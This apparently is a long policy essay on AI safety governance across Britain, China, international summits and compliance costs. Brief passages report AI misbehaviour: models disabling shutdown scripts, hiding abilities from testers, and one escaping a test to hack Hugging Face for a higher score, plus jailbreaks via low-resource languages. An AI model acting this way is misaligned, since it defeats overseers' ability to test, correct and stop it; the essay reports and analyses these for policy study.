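Twelve days later, on 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for an international agreement, the planned Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
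- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham was responding partly to the institute's letter about loss of control. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, welcomed the four principles and said they echoed its report.

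They overlap on incident reports and independent checks, and Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. But his guardrails do not specify how much risk is acceptable or who could stop a release. The committee wanted legal duties, whereas Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help evaluating their models.

At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would require essential services such as energy and water, along with data centres and IT suppliers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and they would face tougher fines. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham's office announced no dedicated AI bill. He instead wanted the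 four principles to start "a conversation about global guardrails" ahead of Britain's G20 presidency, according to Byrne's transcript.

### The fear of losing access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said independent testing of AI models before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced ones. He also said no single country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

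Reynolds points to two problems. One is that British law cannot reach far enough, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and anyone can download the open-weight ones. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) recounts that the government had used this point in September to reject an emergency "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still get it elsewhere. This is persuasive about misuse, because a hacker abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital, but less so about harm to people who use the model in Britain.

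The other problem is bargaining power. Byrne told reporters that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and the EU already regulates American developers this way. But Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it. Constantin reports that officials also worry the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. A legal right of access would help only if companies kept offering their models in Britain, though the present arrangement also lasts only as long as companies choose to cooperate.

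Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames "regulatory friction", but Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 per cent must have other causes, such as different laws or commercial choices. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect of stricter rules, but still a rough one, because the EU differs from Britain in more than its AI Act.

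The risk to access also depends on which duty the law imposes. A company that already sends incident reports to California and the EU would spend little on sending Britain a copy too, and would be unlikely to give up its British customers to avoid doing so. A power to halt releases would be much more likely to drive it away. Reynolds's objection therefore applies to some of the committee's ten gaps far more than to others.

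The government has tried to regulate foreign developers in one area. In October it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise them if they refused. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it could apply to a developer whose model an energy company or data centre relies on. Ministers seem willing to risk friction with American companies to protect the electricity supply, but not to require testing of every frontier model. This fits the institute's turn to security and suggests that how much Britain will give up for AI safety depends heavily on the kind of harm it is trying to prevent.

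Burnham and Reynolds accept costs that fall on taxpayers and on the operators of essential services. They are much less willing to risk British users losing access to frontier models. The Treasury's method would count that loss, but HSE's would not. An international agreement would reduce the risk, because a developer could not escape the rules by leaving Britain if its other large markets had the same ones.

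Waiting for one also carries a risk, because the institute warned about the near future. Britain will hold the G20 presidency throughout 2027. If ministers wait until it ends to introduce a bill, Parliament will begin work on the law in 2028 at the earliest, four years after Labour promised it.

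## China's single word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the name stayed the same in an ordinary Chinese translation. Chinese officials use *anquan* for political stability, lawful content, data protection, defence against hackers and human control over AI. Their binding rules deal mainly with what chatbots tell the public. Officials are also writing more about models that escape control, but mostly in guidance and statements that developers are free to ignore.

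### How translation changes the policy

The title of China's national standard for generative AI contains the word *anquan* twice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it once as "security", in "cybersecurity", and once as "safety" in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. Both choices are reasonable, but an English reader would not guess that the Chinese word is the same.

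China's main guidance on AI risk has the official English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm's summary of the first version, calls it a "Security" framework. The document covers both the misbehaving models that "safety" suggests and the hackers and foreign rivals that "security" suggests. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the "inherent safety risks of AI", which would include an American ban on selling chips to China.

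A third example comes from President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Xi calling on countries to "reinforce the safety baseline". A translator could also have written "hold the security line", which sounds more like policing. The context favours "safety", because Xi goes on to ask that AI always remain under human control. But TC260 uses nearly the same phrase to introduce a list of harms to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival, and neither English word covers all of these.

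China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western readers against seeing only the meaning of the term they already know. Its example is a pledge on AI safety that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024 and published in Chinese and English. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the term has started to include international concerns about existential risk. It could have gained this meaning without losing its older ones.

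Some Chinese engineers also find the word a nuisance. 赵 (2026), a Wuhan University paper titled *此安全非彼安全* ("This *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), proposes translating "security" as *anbao* (安保) and keeping *anquan* mainly for safety. The proposal covers academic and engineering writing and would not change the names of existing laws and standards, so officials could keep using *anquan* for both meanings.

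### The harms that *anquan* covers

China's security services mainly fear social disorder. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a 13 September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen put deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" first and cyber threats to sensitive and personal data second, and did not mention human extinction.

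The concern about stability also appears in China's standards for generative AI. An early version listed more than 30 risks, according to CSET. Some would be familiar to a European regulator, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, and the list of harmful content includes criticism of one-party rule. The European Union, by contrast, counts harm to democratic processes as a systemic risk. A chatbot that gave an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably fail the Chinese test, although its answer would cause no injury or property damage.

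TC260's framework is much closer to Western accounts of frontier risk. It covers people who launch cyberattacks by giving a model instructions in plain language, and agents that start attacks on their own to complete a legitimate task. It also describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from testers. Another example is a model that broke out of a test and hacked a real outside system to improve its score, apparently a reference to the July attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model.

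### Assessments and filings for generative AI

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. A provider that discovers unlawful output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the problem.

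A technical standard of 2024 set out tests for the assessment:

- Staff check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and at least 98 per cent must be acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- It must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample of questions that it ought to answer.

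The last test limits how much usefulness a developer may sacrifice for safety. A company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses all political questions, because some of the harmless questions in the test are about politics. None of the American or European rules on frontier AI has a similar limit.

No official figure exists for the cost of an assessment, but the checking should be cheap. If a person spends two minutes on each item of training data, three on each answer and one on each of 600 refusal questions, the work takes about 193 hours, or roughly five weeks for one employee. Removing unacceptable material from the whole training set and waiting for officials each cost far more, the latter if the company holds back its product in the meantime.

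Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. The rules took effect on 15 August, so Baidu's wait is a poor guide to how long a filing takes today. A Chinese company may also lose fewer customers during a delay than an American one would, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China and domestic rivals have to file too.

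Regulators had first proposed stricter rules. Their draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and given them three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final version calls for "effective measures" to improve the data, drops the three-month deadline, and exempts research and development that a company does not offer to the public. The standards later became narrower too. An early draft of the 2024 standard mentioned deception by AI and help with biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard based on it did not.

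The final national standard adds detail on matters such as keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted work out of training data. In CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

### What the latest framework asks of developers

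TC260 published Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026, according to the state news agency's notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026). It was the third version in three years. The framework contains separate guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users, and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and recommends stronger precautions for higher grades.

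One of its contributors told state media that the approach combines a company's own assessment, third-party verification, and spot checks by regulators (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). The White House Accord has similar layers of control, and neither carries fines. An official from the CAC's technical centre also admitted that China still needs regular specialist testing to find contaminated training data and hidden weaknesses in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's safeguards. China may therefore face the same shortage of qualified evaluators as Illinois and the EU.

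The framework is guidance, so developers break no law by ignoring it and can choose how much to spend on following it. It could still affect future costs. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that the previous version might serve as a foundation for later policy, and notes that Alibaba and Huawei were among its many contributors. Large companies thus have an early chance to object to expensive proposals. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and was maintaining its influence by updating the framework yearly.

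### Development and *anquan* together

Chinese AI documents usually promise equal weight to development and *anquan*. In Framework 3.0, TC260 gives development slightly more weight by calling the promotion of innovation the "first task". It also recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new technology under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. The Interim Measures also promise "inclusive and prudent" regulation, which in practice means waiting to see how a technology develops before restricting it.

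In a July article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, 钟 (2026) uses the principle to criticise both of China's main rivals in regulation. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), 钟 argues that Europe's strict rules are bad for innovation and that America pays too little attention to safety, citing the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. 钟 proposes speeding up governance while continuing to develop and use AI.

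As a limit on cost, the principle is much vaguer than Britain's ALARP. It has no test of gross disproportion and no monetary value for a life, so an official can cite it in support of almost any rule or exemption. China's actual rules are a better guide to how much it will give up for AI safety. Companies must filter training data, test political answers and file with a regulator before they can operate freely, and the government has accepted less useful chatbots as a result. So far, it has been far more reluctant to make companies pay for tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control.

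### The statements of autumn 2026

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. He said the government would also set *anquan* standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the news outlet Caixin (财新网), notes that China still has no single national AI law. In March, the justice minister had promised only to speed up research into one.

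Wang gave no date and listed no duties. The phrase "whole life cycle" could still raise developers' costs, because it might extend the rules to training and internal testing, which the 2023 measures exempt until a company offers a service to the public. Lawmakers could use *anquan* to mean content and data checks at more stages, which would mostly add to work developers already do, or tests for dangerous capabilities before and during training, which would be a new expense.

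On 16 November, *Qiushi* itself published a more striking statement. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the same post, jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

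The cautious reading seems right, at least about costs. The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay's call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats Xi's July speech almost word for word, and the newsletter AI Safety in China found much of that wording in an earlier account of a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. The essay also recommends that governments leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and it does not propose slowing down. It was not the first official text to mention human survival, as TC260 had done so in September. Still, publishing such a warning in a Party journal makes it easier for officials to propose expensive rules later.

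The government was meanwhile moving faster on exports. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and require permission to export tools for discovering vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

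| Document | Status | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Assess, file, and correct unlawful output |
| National standard for generative AI | Formally voluntary, but regulators use it in assessments | Test training data and answers |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | No duty |
| Export list, October 2026 | Draft | Would ban or restrict some exports |
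| NDRC statement, 3 November 2026 | Plan for legislation | No duty yet |
| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November 2026 | Opinion in an official journal | No duty |

### The hacking ability that Moonshot removed

Companies rarely publish how much capability they give up for safety. Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, did so in October 2026 when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. To make the model less useful to criminals, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises.

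Moonshot tested the effect of the filtering by asking the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The model scored 90.5 per cent without the filtering and 81 per cent with it, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which retells a Reuters report. The previous Kimi model scored 33 per cent (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

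The filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, so the model failed about twice as often as it would have otherwise. The score still rose 48 points from the previous model's, compared with 57.5 without filtering. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The company says the model kept its general programming skills. The filtering will also make the model less useful to some people looking for weaknesses in their own software, though they too have a much better tool than before.

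No Chinese rule in force set a maximum hacking score or required Moonshot to remove this material. The draft export list came out only about a week before the release, and Moonshot could hardly have filtered and retrained such a large model in that time, although it may have expected some controls. Moonshot explained that it did not want to release open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. That is a weaker promise than avoiding dangerous capabilities, because the acceptable level rises whenever another developer's model improves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have similar clauses on rivals' models.

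Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to InternetUA. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot watch what people do with their copies. TC260 also warns in Framework 3.0 that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot update all the copies. Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection than teaching a model to refuse, since a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the model never acquired. But a group with enough computing power can train the model in the missing skills, and a model that already scores 81 per cent may not need much more training.

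Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because openness also helps defenders, whose security teams can inspect and adapt the models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A hospital could run such a model on its own machines without sending details of its security weaknesses to an outside company. Chinese regulators keep some control at home, because anyone who builds a public chatbot on the weights in China must still follow the 2023 measures. A person who downloads the weights in another country, or runs them privately, does not have to file anything.

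## International summits and the search for a shared definition

Between 2023 and 2026 governments held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At each one, most of the governments attending agreed on a text. The texts are not binding, so they impose no direct costs, but they show which harms governments as different as America's and China's are willing to name together. The 2026 text named far fewer dangers than the 2023 one, although many more countries signed it.

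### Four declarations

| Summit | Who agreed | Harms named | On innovation and cost | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, loss of privacy | Countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals" | China |
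| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Inequality, market concentration, effects on jobs and energy, damage to information | Innovation should "thrive" | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, at first count | Demands on energy and natural resources | "Industry-led voluntary measures" | No leading AI power |

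In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments called bias, privacy and human rights "critically important" but wrote that "particular safety risks" arose from the most capable models, which they warned could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They let each country classify risks according to its own circumstances, and so decide what burden was proportionate.

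John Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley Declaration used "safety" to cover almost every value. PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* made nearly the opposite complaint, that it did little about present-day harms. Both were partly right, because governments listed ordinary harms at the start of the declaration and then limited their joint agenda to frontier risks.

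Ministers went furthest toward a shared definition in Seoul. Their statement, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), says that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government called this the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

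China signed neither the ministers' statement nor a separate declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. The leaders promised to promote "democratic values", which could explain why China did not sign their declaration, but the ministers made no such promise.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) notes that China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. America's vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and warned that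 excessive regulation could kill the industry. Since the statement contained no duties for developers, he was presumably more worried about where such agreements might lead than about the statement itself.

All the leading AI powers, as well as Russia, signed the declaration in New Delhi. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the text with its first 89 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety". Its passage on "secure and trusted AI" mentions "potential security aspects" without naming any. Signing probably didn't require any government to change a policy.

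The summits' names changed as each host chose one that suited what it wanted from AI, and after Seoul no host put catastrophic risk first. At Bletchley, governments expected to hold "future international AI Safety Summits". Six months later South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit, with innovation and inclusivity added to the agenda, and leaders there were already calling the next one the AI Action Summit. France used that summit to announce projects, such as a platform for public-interest AI. India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the Global South, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. It concentrated on economic development, skills and cheaper access to AI.

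### What the companies promised in Seoul

On the first day in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

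Each company set its own thresholds, which determined how often it would have to hold back a model. It was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but did not need anyone's approval. It could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place, which made companies hard to compare. A company that tolerated 50 deaths and one that tolerated 5,000 could both have kept the promise, and the second would probably have spent less on safeguards. Each company also judged for itself whether it had crossed a threshold, and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

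Governments had no limit of their own to offer instead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked everyone he met in Seoul what safety meant to them and got "a different answer from each person", according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). He doubted that companies could reach a consensus alone, or that any consensus they reached would be the right one. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

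Most of the companies published something. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, months after the deadline, the list included no framework from Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection or the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other ten of the original 16 companies had a full framework. The ministers had promised shared thresholds a day after the companies promised their own, but they produced none in time for the Paris summit.

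### What scientists could agree on

At Bletchley the British government also announced a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, as a minister explained in a letter to Parliament. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, which 33 governments had backed by 2025. The report summarises the evidence and describes where experts disagree, but does not recommend policies. Governments can therefore back it even if they disagree about how likely loss of control is.

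*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government brought researchers together to agree on what to study next. A committee of eight, including Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted a synthesis of the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen other research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries then commented on the draft in writing and at a meeting in April 2025, and the committee revised it several times to keep the points most participants agreed on.

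The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities avoids arguments about terminology by describing safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure" and saying that its definitions are no better than anyone else's. It also excludes research on policy. Much of the remaining research is work that rivals have reason to share, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. It suggests that rivals might also share carefully defined risk thresholds.

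The 2026 update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), covers research on harms ranging from biological weapons and loss of control to sexual abuse images and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, though all took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. The update also adds a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent, such as by repairing software in critical infrastructure faster.

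None of this settles how much harm is too much. Suppose a chatbot reinforces a dangerous delusion in 500 conversations a day. A stricter filter would halve that number but also turn away 20,000 people a day who wanted ordinary help with their distress. Researchers can measure both effects, but not whether preventing 250 of those conversations is worth refusing 20,000 people, or who should decide. Casper and Mindermann call for research into "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" from biological misuse, but a government would still have to choose one.

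Casper and Mindermann also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, more research will not remove all of the remaining risk, because some of it depends on how much companies are willing to spend on safety and how much governments will make them spend.

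### The institutes' network

In Seoul, leaders also announced a "shared ambition" to connect their countries' safety institutes. The group started work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain and America had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

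The new name fairly describes what the members can do together. Two institutes can measure how often a model completes a hacking task without agreeing on whether the result means the model is unsafe. But they have limited staff and must choose what to measure first, so they still have to consider which harms matter.

### Whether access and language belong in safety

Many governments and scholars in Asia, Africa and Latin America object that wealthy countries have defined safety around their own fears. Their argument about language is the easiest to accept, because developers do most of their training and testing in English, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Telugu. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's refusals by translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little training data. Ministers in Seoul put this concern under the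 heading "Safety" and asked for test methods that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity".

The argument about access is broader. A clinic that cannot afford a diagnostic model may lose patients the model would have helped save, and a bank that cannot use the best models to find holes in its software is exposed to criminals who use them for that purpose. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has described a national programme to provide computing power "across every district and language", The Press reports. In September 2026 an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit auditor Humane Intelligence,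 told reporters in Seoul that very few people and organisations build AI and profit from it.

The usual reply is that such a broad term cannot guide tests. An evaluator has to measure something about the model and know which result counts as a failure. The success rate of jailbreaks in Swahili meets these requirements, but unequal access does not, because it depends on prices, electricity and export rules as well as on the model. A broad definition can also hide a conflict between goals. Publishing a model's weights gives a poor country's hospitals a free tool, but it also gives criminals a copy that nobody can recall. If "safety" includes both access and protection from misuse, no one can say whether publication makes the model safer.

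The reply is persuasive about testing, but it does not show that lack of access is harmless. Officials could keep access out of the definition of safety and still count lost access as a cost of any rule that delays or restricts a model. The British Treasury's method would count that loss for British users but not for patients in Kenya. The Seoul ministers made a similar split, putting languages in testing under "Safety" and most of the rest under "Inclusivity".

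### What a Manchester Compact would have to define

Britain hopes to conclude the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham said in September that governments rather than technology companies should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Modi had proposed a global compact at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, with human oversight, transparency and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* reports that the United States had already rejected centralised international control. Trump boycotted that summit for other reasons.

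Burnham's four guardrails are easy to support because they leave the main terms open:

| Guardrail | What governments would have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Whose wishes count when a user, a developer and a government disagree, and whether anyone can "step in" once a model's weights are public |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Whether a theft or near miss counts as an incident before anyone is hurt, and whether "quick" means 24 hours or 15 days |
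| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Whether they check against the developer's own framework or a common limit, and whether China would accept British or American experts |
| AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether wider access is part of the good |

G20 members could agree to the first guardrail, that humans must control AI, while having different humans in mind. For example, a Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square is doing what its government wants but may be doing the opposite of what its user wants.

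Britain also inherits an agreement on the cost of regulating AI. In September 2026, ministers from every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), an American proposal. The published text asks governments to use existing rules for each sector where appropriate and to confine new regulation to the gaps. This is milder than The Star's account, which says the document urges countries not to create new regulators for AI. The text also asks governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they evaluate rules.

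Estimating the cost of delay is reasonable, and none of the four AI summits had called for it so directly. But the principles do not also require governments to estimate the cost of a catastrophe, so an official who followed them literally could produce a detailed figure for delay and only a general reference to risk. In an accompanying statement, the G20 (2026) ministers affirmed that consumers would decide which models best met their needs "through free market competition". Competition gives developers little reason to protect people who are not their customers, such as the victims of an attack that a model helps to plan. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, supported the principles but said that recent attacks by rogue models required governments to coordinate closely.

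G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Florida in December. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before then. If these include measurable thresholds, Britain will be taking up work that ministers promised in Seoul but did not finish. Standards that cover only how to test a model would be easier for the G20 to adopt, but each government or developer would still decide which results were bad enough to stop a release.

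## What compliance costs and how much the risk would justify spending

To set a sensible limit on the cost of AI safety, a government needs to know how much its rules cost developers and how much preventing the harm is worth. One estimate puts the cost of paperwork under New York's first frontier AI bill at about a thousandth of a large developer's revenue. A Stanford economist's estimate of what the United States should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe averages 8 per cent of GDP. Both estimates rest on weak evidence, and the second also seems to contain a mistake.

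### Hours of work under New York's original bill

While New York's legislature was debating the RAISE Act, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so compliance in the first year would take the work of about half to one and a half full-time employees.

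Rinehart used an earlier text that still included audits and whistleblower protection. Legislators later removed both, so the final law should take less work in those areas, though it adds some filing.

Rinehart had already tried the method on three other rules, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Officials had published their own estimates for these, which allows a comparison:

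| Rule | Official estimate, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule for frontier developers (proposed under Biden) | 333 hours | 280 | 1,140 and 380 |
| California privacy rules: risk assessments | 120 hours | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California privacy rules: automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 80–300 | 450–730 |

Rinehart concludes that the language models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did. That is true of later years under the California rules, but ChatGPT's first-year estimates are close to or below the official ones. Claude's figure for the federal rule is four times ChatGPT's.

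The official figures are a poor basis for comparison. The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. Dividing by five gives 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. Trade associations told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. One executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but runs a business that helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

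Federal auditors who reviewed 200 official estimates of this kind in 2018 found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart hopes language models will eventually do better, and calls the present estimates "heroic". They are useful as a rough guess at the amount of paperwork. But a language model has no experience of complying with a law, and agreement between several models might only mean that they were trained on the same documents.

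### The source of the 17 per cent

The claim that the EU's AI Act adds 17 per cent to the cost of AI comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues finished the study for the European Commission in April 2021, three years before the Act became law. They took five requirements from a 2020 Commission policy paper and estimated what each would cost for an "AI unit", a hypothetical system that costs €170,000 to develop.

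| Requirement | Yearly cost per AI unit |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

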